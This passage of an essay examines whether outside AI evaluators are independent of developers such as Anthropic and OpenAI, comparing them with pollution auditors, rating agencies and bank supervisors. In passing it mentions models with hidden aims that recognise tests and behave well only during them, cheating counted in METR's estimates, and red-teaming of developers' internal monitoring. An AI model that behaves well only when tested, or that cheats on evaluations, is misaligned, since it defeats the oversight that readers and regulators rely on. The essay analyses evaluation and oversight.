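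A certification label is meant to spare people this work. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 more about an existing label. The label increased people's stated willingness to trust and use AI in both low-stakes and high-stakes situations. It eased worries about privacy more than about how well the AI performed. But participants judged hypothetical systems, and the study did not compare good certifiers with bad ones, so it could not show whether people would notice the difference.

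Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) addressed this question more directly in *In Seal We Trust?*, an online experiment on seals for AI systems. The seals generally made no difference to trust, but they increased it among participants who trusted the issuing institution. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood these seals least.

The studies' results therefore differ on whether a label alone increases trust. The later study suggests that the certifier's reputation matters, which is encouraging if certifiers earn their reputations by doing careful work. But neither study shows that people can tell a careful certifier from a careless one with a good reputation.

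### Disclosing a conflict of interest

A well-known experiment suggests that readers who know a developer paid an evaluator may still discount its report too little. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar and paid them more for accurate guesses. The estimators saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but they received a suggestion from an adviser who had a better look. Some advisers also earned more when the guesses were accurate, while others earned more when the guesses were high. The researchers told one group of estimators about this conflict of interest.

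Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16.50 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. They guessed less accurately and earned less money than estimators who had not been told.

The same researchers tested possible explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or because they feel a warning has made exaggeration fair. The researchers also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side helped. The hospital buyer could similarly read a report the vendor paid for alongside one it didn't pay for.

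Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure people to follow the advice they receive. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found in *The Burden of Disclosure* that people sometimes trusted an adviser less after the disclosure but felt more pressure to comply, because refusing might look like an accusation or deprive the adviser of a benefit. The pressure eased when people could decide in private or when someone else disclosed the conflict. Someone reading an evaluator's report alone would probably feel less of this pressure than a patient facing her doctor.

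These experiments do not show that evaluators should hide their funding. An evaluator that hopes to publish for years has more to lose from exaggeration than an adviser in a short experiment, and expert readers may correct for bias more accurately than students guessing the value of coins. Disclosure can also discourage conflicts of interest. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. An evaluator that must publish its contracts might likewise turn down terms it would not want readers to see.

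## What happens in other industries when auditors depend on those they audit?

A conflict of interest matters to readers only if it changes what evaluators report. AI evaluation is too new to offer much evidence on this, but other industries have relied on outside examiners for decades. Researchers have compared those examiners' reports with independent measurements, or with another examiner's report on the same bond or bank.

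### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and filed a report with the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

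The low price of audits suggested that something was wrong. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but an audit of a typical textile plant should have cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. In interviews, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions. About half kept hiring their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

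- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
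- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also did back-checks at some of the plants that hired their own auditors. These auditors did not know that anyone might check their work.

Auditors at those plants reported that 93% of readings for airborne particles were within the legal limit, but the back-checks found that only 41% were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. If plants had been aiming for that band to cut costs, the back-checks would have bunched there too. The researchers concluded that auditors had made up figures chosen to avoid attention.

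The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The results for all pollutants also show how much a favourable reading was worth to the regulator:

| | Plants that hired their own auditors | Plants under the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported (at most) | 35% | 86% |
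| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was (at most) | 66% | 92% |

The last two rows follow from the first two. If 44% of readings broke the limit and auditors reported only about 15% as doing so, they cannot have caught much more than a third of the violations. In the earlier model, an honest evaluator caught 90% of real problems. For that model to match the share of violations the Gujarat auditors missed, the chance of capture, *c*, would have to be about 60%. That is far above the 20% used in most of the earlier examples, but it describes one badly run market, not auditors in general.

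In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. So the improvement did not come from the reform attracting more honest firms. The reform did not make the firms entirely honest, though. Under it, 39% of auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

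About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at all the plants they could. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reform than in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of the gap, and giving the highest readings less weight reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

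The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but more than 70% of the time when a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to punishment.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and some would probably have failed alone. If plants had kept choosing their auditors, a central pool would not have stopped them from looking for lenient ones. Without back-checks, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and still skipped the measurements. With back-checks alone, auditors would still have had a reason to seek a reputation for leniency, since that was how they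 won clients.

Some evidence points to the effects of individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution at the plants under the reform had fallen gradually during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when pay for accuracy began. The other plants showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, if nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. Back-checks may also have had a separate effect. Audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked became more accurate at plants that hired their own auditors, perhaps because they realised that someone might check there as well.

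Higher pay alone was probably not enough. Audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra income but still reported less pollution at the plants that had hired them.

A fund that pays AI evaluators on developers' behalf might be a good idea, but the Gujarat results don't show that it would work if developers still chose the evaluators and nobody repeated the tests. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, and that the effects might fade after two years if, for example, the back-checkers began colluding with the auditors. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300.

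### Who pays for bond ratings

Credit-rating agencies publish opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read the ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. In the four years between, both agencies rated many of the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

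*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Without the comparison to Moody's, the rise could have been explained by companies becoming safer.

The study's obvious weakness is that nobody assigned the switch at random, so something else about S&P may have changed in 1974. But Jiang and colleagues found that S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds with a greater conflict of interest, meaning those that would bring in larger fees or had lower credit quality. A general change in its standards should have raised the other bonds' ratings too. The ratings alone also cannot show which agency was right, because S&P may have been too harsh when investors were paying.

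Later research suggests the same. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang, who studied collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), investments built from bundles of other debts. Inside one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged CDOs more accurately than the team that dealt with clients.

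The length of the relationship seems to matter as well as the fees. Mählmann (2011) found in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* that companies that had been with a rating agency longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. The companies may have learned how to present themselves to the agency, or the agency may have become reluctant to upset them. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

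Ownership may also influence ratings, even when the rated companies pay nothing extra. Moody's sold shares to the public in 2000, and from 2001 to 2010 two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5% of it. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds from companies in which these investors also had important stakes. Moody's rated those bonds more favourably than S&P did, and the gap was wider where the stakes were larger or had been held longer.

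*Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), a report from the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends this system. It concludes that charging issuers gives markets a stronger and less biased signal than charging investors or having governments sponsor ratings. It points out that even for mortgage-backed securities and CDOs in the 2008–2009 financial crisis, lower-rated investments defaulted more often over ten years than higher-rated ones, as they should have.

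That suggests the ratings had some value, but ratings can put investments in the right order and still be too generous to all of them. If 5% of the top-rated investments default and 40% of the low-rated ones do, the order is right, but an investor who took the top rating to mean that almost none would default has been misled. A reader of AI evaluations could make the same mistake by relying on a sound ranking of models to decide whether the best one is safe enough.

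Charging the reader doesn't always remove the conflict either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations let some investors hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so investors who want a high return can benefit from a generous rating too. Similarly, a hospital that has already decided to buy an AI scribe and needs a report to satisfy its board may not want a demanding evaluator, even if the hospital is paying for the evaluation.

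### Shopping for a favourable opinion

Bond issuers can mislead investors by publishing only the best of several ratings, even if every rating agency is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) model agencies whose forecasts of an asset's value are right on average. An issuer that can collect several forecasts and choose which to publish will publish the highest, which is usually too high. An AI developer can mislead readers in the same way if it commissions several reports and publishes only the best.

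Suppose an asset deserves a score of 70 out of 100, and each agency's score is 70 plus a random error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. On average, the higher of two independent scores will be 0.56*σ* above the true value, and the highest of three will be 0.85*σ* above it. For a simple asset, the agencies might disagree by only a point or so. If *σ* is 1, choosing the highest of three scores raises the published score to about 70.8 on average, which hardly matters. For a complicated asset, if *σ* is 10, the same choice raises it to about 78.5.

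Skreta and Veldkamp use ratings shopping to explain why ratings became inflated only shortly before the financial crisis, even though issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. They argue that assets had become more complex, so honest agencies disagreed more about them and issuers had more to gain by shopping around for the best rating.

If the issuer had to publish every score it commissioned, readers could take the average, and the bias would disappear. Charging in advance helps less. In 2008 the attorney general of New York reached an agreement with the agencies that required issuers to pay up front, a reform that Duflo and colleagues mention. An agency then earns something even if the issuer dislikes its opinion, but upfront payment alone does not oblige the issuer to publish it.

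Questions about advanced AI are like complicated assets in this sense. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted cheating. METR published every estimate, but if three honest evaluators had each chosen a different way of counting, a developer free to choose between them could have picked the figure that suited its purpose.

Shopping for evaluators also affects which ones stay in business. In Gujarat, plants could look for an auditor who would give them a good report, so a reputation for leniency brought in work. Strict auditors would have lost clients to lenient ones even if no auditor ever changed its standards.

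### Judgement and fees in company audits

An auditor in Gujarat who wrote down a reading without taking it presumably knew it was false. Accountants who audit a company's books more often have to make judgements, such as how much of the money its customers owe will be paid. They can give a biased answer without feeling dishonest. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests.

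*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2006) offers a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often do not realise how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. For instance, an accountant might accept a slightly optimistic estimate one year and a slightly more optimistic one the next, without ever deciding to mislead anyone. If the theory is right, penalties will deter less than one might hope, because people do not fear punishment for something they don't believe they are doing.

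The Gujarat experiment is only a partial test of this. Firms changed their reports when their incentives changed, so any ties they had to clients were not permanent. But the reform also stopped plants from choosing their auditors, so the experiment does not show that a bonus for accuracy would correct the judgement of an accountant who still worked for the client.

Direct evidence about company audits is mixed. American accounting firms used to earn large sums by selling consulting and other services to companies they audited, and critics worried that they would go easy on such valuable clients. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found some support for this concern. Companies that bought more of these services from their auditors were more likely to report profits that narrowly met or beat forecasts. They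 also made larger discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that depend on managers' judgement.

In the same year, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam looked at companies in financial distress in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* Auditors who seriously doubt that a company will survive are supposed to say so in a going-concern opinion. The study found no significant link between non-audit fees and auditors' willingness to issue one. It attributed this to auditors having more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than they could gain by pleasing a client.

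The main argument that auditors can be independent of the companies that pay them is that they need to protect their reputations. A large accounting firm can survive the loss of any one client more easily than the loss of investors' confidence. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but that premium did not stop widespread false reporting. In the United States, Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002, after the scandal over its client Enron, showed that a ruined reputation could destroy an audit firm, but that risk had not prevented the scandal.

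The two studies of fees may both be right, because they looked at different decisions. If an auditor gives no warning and the company goes bankrupt a few months later, everyone can see the mistake, and investors may sue, but if an auditor accepts a generous estimate, the error may never be discovered. Neither study was an experiment, and companies that buy a lot of consulting may differ from others in ways that also affect their accounts. Still, this explanation fits the bond ratings and the particle readings, where the bias was also greatest in cases that were hard to check or unlikely to attract attention.

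AI evaluators would then be more reliable at checking whether an AI medical scribe gets drug names right than at checking whether a model has hidden aims, because doctors would soon notice a wrong drug name.

### Bank supervisors who take turns

Bank supervisors are public officials with legal powers, and some of them work on site at the banks. Anthropic has compared METR's staff inside the company to these resident examiners, so the examiners' track record is relevant here.

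American banks can also choose their supervisor, by taking either a state or a national charter. Critics have warned since at least the 1970s that regulators might compete for banks by being lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of Countrywide, a mortgage lender that moved to a different regulator in 2007 after its existing ones had become more critical of its practices. Riskier banks may seek out lenient regulators, so a simple comparison of strict and lenient regulators would be misleading.

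The paper avoids this problem by using a rule from a 1994 law. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, with an examination every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. They alternate regardless of the bank's condition. Both apply the same rules and score the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on a scale called CAMELS, which covers areas such as capital, loans and management. The score affects how much the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it can merge or open branches.

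From 1996 to 2010, federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades to banks' scores, and 69% of the downgrades to 3 or worse. State supervisors made the rest and were also more likely to upgrade, so a typical bank's score worsened after a federal visit and partly recovered after a state one. The gap was widest for the quality of management, which is probably the part of the score that leaves the most room for discretion.

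Banks responded to the stricter supervisors by holding more capital and reporting more bad loans during federal turns. Some of these changes began before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing for them. If so, the real difference between the supervisors was larger than the difference in their scores.

Agarwal and colleagues reject the idea that the arrangement was a sensible division of labor, with state supervisors doing routine check-ups and federal ones doing thorough examinations. State supervisors kept reversing federal supervisors' decisions, which they would not do if they were only handling routine check-ups. They were also most lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when banks most needed a thorough examination.

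The harm from leniency is harder to establish. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and more of their banks could not repay government money from the financial crisis. But a weak local economy could cause both leniency and failures. Comparing individual banks gives somewhat better evidence, since banks with a larger gap between their state and federal scores were more likely to fail later. The 2013 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* stated that inconsistent supervision makes regulation less effective, while the abstract of the published version says only that it may. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) still relies on the basic finding about leniency to study what happened to banks that had stricter supervision early in the crisis.

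The main reason for the leniency seems to have been concern for the local economy, and local unemployment explained more of it than any other factor. State supervisors also had less money and fewer skilled staff. The evidence did not support explanations based on corruption, including the idea that supervisors went easy on banks in the hope of a job. A supervisor who worries that a downgrade would hurt local employers may be acting from public spirit, but the score is still too generous. AI evaluators could have similar motives if they believed, for instance, that a developer's success was good for their country or for safety.

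### Deference at the New York Fed

Federal supervisors may have been stricter than state ones, but they were not necessarily strict enough. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a Columbia Business School professor and former banker, to find out what the bank should learn from the financial crisis. Beim worked on this over the summer with eight of the bank's senior vice presidents. In *Testimony of David O. Beim*, given to a Senate committee, Beim (2014) recalled that Dudley had wanted complete candour and that their report was never meant to be public. It became public because the commission investigating the crisis demanded a large number of documents and posted them online.

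The report found that supervisors deferred too much to banks, which made them less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up. A supervisor quoted in a footnote said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Beim said that senior officers asked him to remove the quotation and that he refused.

Beim describes a strong form of capture, in which regulators give companies benefits such as protection from competition, and a weak form, in which regulators fail to enforce the rules. He found a great deal of the weak form but no evidence that the New York Fed had put banks' interests ahead of the public's.

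He gives two explanations for the deference. One is that supervisors hoped for better-paid jobs at the banks, and his main proposal was to ban them from working in the industry for three years after they left. The other is that supervisors depended on the banks to explain things. Around 1980, when Beim ran investment banking at Bankers Trust, the New York Fed sent a team to learn about swaps, then a new kind of financial contract. He explained them for several hours, but the officials left with only an elementary understanding. He told the senators that regulators can demand data, but they also need insight into what the data mean, and bankers share that insight only when the relationship is friendly.

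His first explanation could be right even though the study of state and federal supervisors found no sign that job prospects mattered. That study was about why state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones. If both groups hoped equally for jobs at banks, that hope could soften all their scores without explaining any difference between them. The study also covered mostly small banks, while the New York Fed supervised some of the largest. Still, Beim presented his view about jobs as a belief and had not measured it.

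His second explanation applies more directly to evaluators who work inside AI companies. When confidential evidence is ambiguous, as METR found at Anthropic, the company's own staff are often best placed to interpret it, and an evaluator who has annoyed them may get the documents without their help. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer, and whose staff would never work there, would have this reason to stay on good terms with the developer's staff.

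The evidence from the New York Fed is much weaker than that from Gujarat. It consists mostly of what insiders at one institution told one another after a disaster, when everyone was looking for faults. It is still useful because the supervisors' critics included senior officials of the same organisation, who had little reason to exaggerate.

### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat reform depended on being able to measure the same chimney again ten days later. A group of hospitals could do something similar with AI scribes by replaying a fifth of an evaluator's recordings and comparing the number of errors. A judgement that a model has no hidden aims is much harder to back-check. A second evaluator could repeat the tests and expose invented results, but if a model with hidden aims recognised the tests and behaved well in them, both evaluators would reach the same wrong answer. For the same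 reason, nobody could pay evaluators of hidden aims according to their accuracy.

Researchers also need many cases to detect bias. No single examination would have revealed that state supervisors were lenient, because any one generous score could have been an honest disagreement. A researcher would need about 135 downgrades to have an 80% chance of telling a 62–38 split from an even one. Evaluators of the most advanced AI models have published far fewer adverse reports than that on comparable questions. If they were as lenient as state bank supervisors, the public record would not show it, so the lack of evidence of bias is little reassurance.

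Legal duties also differ between these industries and AI. Gujarat's plants had to submit audits, and the regulator could cut off their electricity. American banks cannot refuse an examination, and a bad score costs them money. The Gujarat plants that faced the mildest penalties barely changed their behaviour. Most outside evaluators of AI work by agreement with the developer and have no power to penalise it. More honest reports might still help buyers and governments, but there is less reason to expect them to change what developers do.

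The argument from reputation depends on auditors having many clients, so that a good name matters more to them than any one client. Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from, and the Gujarat experiment could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and few organisations have the skills to evaluate them, so an evaluator that fell out with one developer could lose much of its work or its access. In a lottery among three or four evaluators, developers would also have a good idea of whom they would get.

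The market for AI scribes is closer to the one in Gujarat, because it has many vendors (Ontario alone approved 20) and clinicians can recognise the errors that matter most. A health ministry could charge each vendor a fixed fee, assign evaluators at random, have a second team replay some of the recordings without warning, and pay more to evaluators whose error counts the second team confirmed.

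## How dependent are AI evaluators on the companies they evaluate?

Gujarat's auditors depended on fees from the plants they inspected. Evaluators of the most advanced AI models can depend on developers in other ways too. An evaluator that accepts no fee from a developer may still use the developer's models for free, have friends on the developer's staff, take money from donors who own part of the company, or need the company's permission to see anything that isn't public. Some critics argue that these ties make outside evaluation close to worthless. Others say evaluators have the opposite bias and exaggerate the dangers. Most of the argument is about METR, which evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI.

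### Money and free computing

METR takes no payment from AI developers for its evaluations and is funded by donations. In August 2026, it reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months.

The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR does accept something worth money from developers. They give it tokens, the units of text they use to measure and charge for use of their models. Gyges is sure that METR would never resell them, but does not think an evaluator can call itself independent while accepting millions of dollars' worth of a developer's main product.

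METR could probably manage without free tokens by paying to use public models and running fewer tests. Gyges puts its staff at about 35, so the new donation commitments come to roughly $2 million per employee, although donors may spread the money over several years. But however much money METR has, it needs a developer's permission to use an unreleased model or see the private records of how the developer trained it. That need for permission makes METR more dependent on developers than the free tokens do.

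Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally charges the organisations it works for a fair market price and refuses any pay that depends on the outcome. It accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and staff with a financial interest in a developer take no part in evaluating it. These rules stop a developer from buying a particular result, but the developer can still hire a different evaluator next time. The same hope of repeat business tempted the auditors in Gujarat. METR's approach avoids that temptation but makes METR depend on its donors.

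Funding from the company being evaluated is most misleading when readers don't know about it. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025 one of Epoch's contractors complained publicly that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. It had agreed only verbally not to train on them, although Epoch was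 holding back a separate set as a check.

When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. OpenAI may have got its higher original score by using a more powerful setup and a different selection of problems, so the gap does not show that it cheated. But people who read the original score could not take OpenAI's role in the test into account, and the mathematicians had no chance to decide whether to work for OpenAI.

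### Friends, colleagues and donors

Gyges quotes METR as saying that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic if it had to be as independent as the law requires accountants to be. In 2016, the accounting firm Ernst & Young agreed to pay $9.3 million to settle charges that two of its audit partners had become too close to people at client companies.

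Friendship can affect a report without anyone noticing. An evaluator who has lunch every day with the engineers she is checking may find their explanations more convincing than a stranger would. She may also learn more from them, as Beim thought supervisors learned more from friendly bankers. An evaluator who avoided all friendships might be more independent but less well informed.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) extends the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. He describes people moving between AI companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran a programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, a member of the Forum. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. These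 careers are unsurprising in a small field, but they make agreement between evaluators less informative.

Donors can have a stake in a developer too. Gyges points to Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of nonprofit work on AI. Its main backers are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the research centre from which METR split off. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut this tie, but notes that METR recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects the money was always likely to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

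In a post on X, the commentator Kevin Bass (2026) gave figures for the donors' stake in Anthropic. He wrote that Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, held stock worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. If he is right, a report that cut Anthropic's value by 1% would cost the foundation about $77 million, more than METR raised in six months.

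METR takes no cash from developers, and any influence would have to pass through several organisations with purposes of their own, so Bass is wrong to conclude that METR is on Anthropic's payroll. A foundation that spends money to reduce the dangers of AI may want to hear bad news about Anthropic, even if its portfolio loses value as a result. It is more plausible that evaluators hesitate to damage a company whose success pays for much of their field, which they could do without any donor asking them for anything.

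Bak-Coleman quotes METR's written test for conflicts of interest. METR asks staff to write down the full details of a potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is sensible because it covers friendships and donors as well as shareholdings. Bak-Coleman thinks the field as a whole fails it, and asks how people would feel about an environmental watchdog whose donors had made their money from BP and Shell.

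The test's weakness is that METR's own staff have to imagine the outsider's answer. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. Publishing the written details with each report would be cheaper, but it would expose the private lives of people at METR and the developer. Readers would also have to decide how much to discount the report, and the coin-jar experiments suggest that they would discount it too little.

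### Does METR's record show a bias?

METR's defenders can point to its findings. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's case on misalignment far from adequate. The following month, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the danger of models automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. METR did the same at OpenAI in the autumn, with a colleague from Redwood Research, and found vulnerabilities there too.

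An evaluator that always reported favourably, like the captured one in the earlier model, would have published none of this. But the record does not rule out a milder bias. In its reviews of May, October and November 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but agreed with its conclusion that the risk was low. An honest evaluator would write such reports if the risk was low, but so might one that wanted to be candid while staying on good terms with Anthropic. The two evaluators would report differently if the evidence suggested that a model was too dangerous to release, because saying so could cost the developer a lot of money.

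Some critics make the opposite charge, that evaluators lean towards alarm. Many evaluators have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members often worry about catastrophes from AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for these links. The Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom", according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). The administration's critics call these attacks a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI.

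Bass argues that the organisations that fund METR also pay for alarming journalism about AI, so the same donors promote the problem and then the solution. An evaluator that raises money to study catastrophic risks does have a reason to find them. People who think AI might kill everyone are also more likely to apply to work there, which could bias the evaluator's judgement even if money played no part.

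Some of METR's published results count against the charge that it is biased towards alarm. In July 2025 it reported a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their work when they could use AI tools. It has also repeatedly judged Anthropic's risks to be low. Such a bias could still affect how it words warnings or which dangers it studies.

Together, the two charges give a reader reason to put less weight on an evaluator's reports, whether favourable or adverse. Suppose she gives an evaluator a 10% chance of always reporting favourably and a 10% chance of always raising the alarm. With the same honest error rates as in the earlier model, a favourable report multiplies the odds that a system is safe by about 4.6 instead of 9, and an adverse report divides them by the same amount. If she starts out 80% sure that the system is safe, a favourable report raises that to about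 95% instead of 97%, and an adverse report lowers it to about 47% instead of 31%.

Defenders of the current evaluators also argue that there is nobody better. Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and most of them learned by working for a developer or for a group that the same donors fund. A rule against such ties would exclude many of the people who can do the work. This shortage is a good reason for developers and governments to keep using these evaluators, but it doesn't make them less biased, so it gives readers no more reason to believe them.

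### Access that a developer can withdraw

Until recently, outside evaluators usually had only brief access to a model, on terms the developer set. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it had ten business days with the model. It ran a few tests of its own but based its assessment mainly on information Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all of this at the top of its report.

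That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more ambitious proposal in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Gyges quotes. Every leading developer would give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did. Mowshowitz writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same on 12 September. The AI Evaluator Forum also cites calls for embedded evaluation from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

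Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is much less than Amodei asked for in his essay, since a company could keep the pledge by hiring an evaluator and showing it very little. Apollo Research warned at the end of September that embedded evaluations might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

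None of these promises gives an evaluator a right to stay. Gyges points out that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice". An evaluator in that position might try to keep its place without lying, by putting off an awkward question until the next review, when it expects to have better evidence. Donations protect METR's salaries if Anthropic ends the arrangement, but METR would lose the inside view that makes its reports worth reading.

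### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic began to carry out its promise on 15 October by giving six METR employees access close to that of its own staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they also have company equipment and a place to work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stresses that the company cannot veto what they publish. This is a clear improvement on September, when Anthropic could edit the text. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

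Anthropic can still require redactions, though its October terms keep them narrow. Three weeks later, METR described a broader right, saying Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment of AI research at the company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and tell readers when they relied on redacted material. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so redactions under this broader right stay narrow only if the company chooses to use it sparingly.

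OpenAI, by contrast, published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September. These include time for the company to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. In November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined piece of work. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can choose what to look for within that run.

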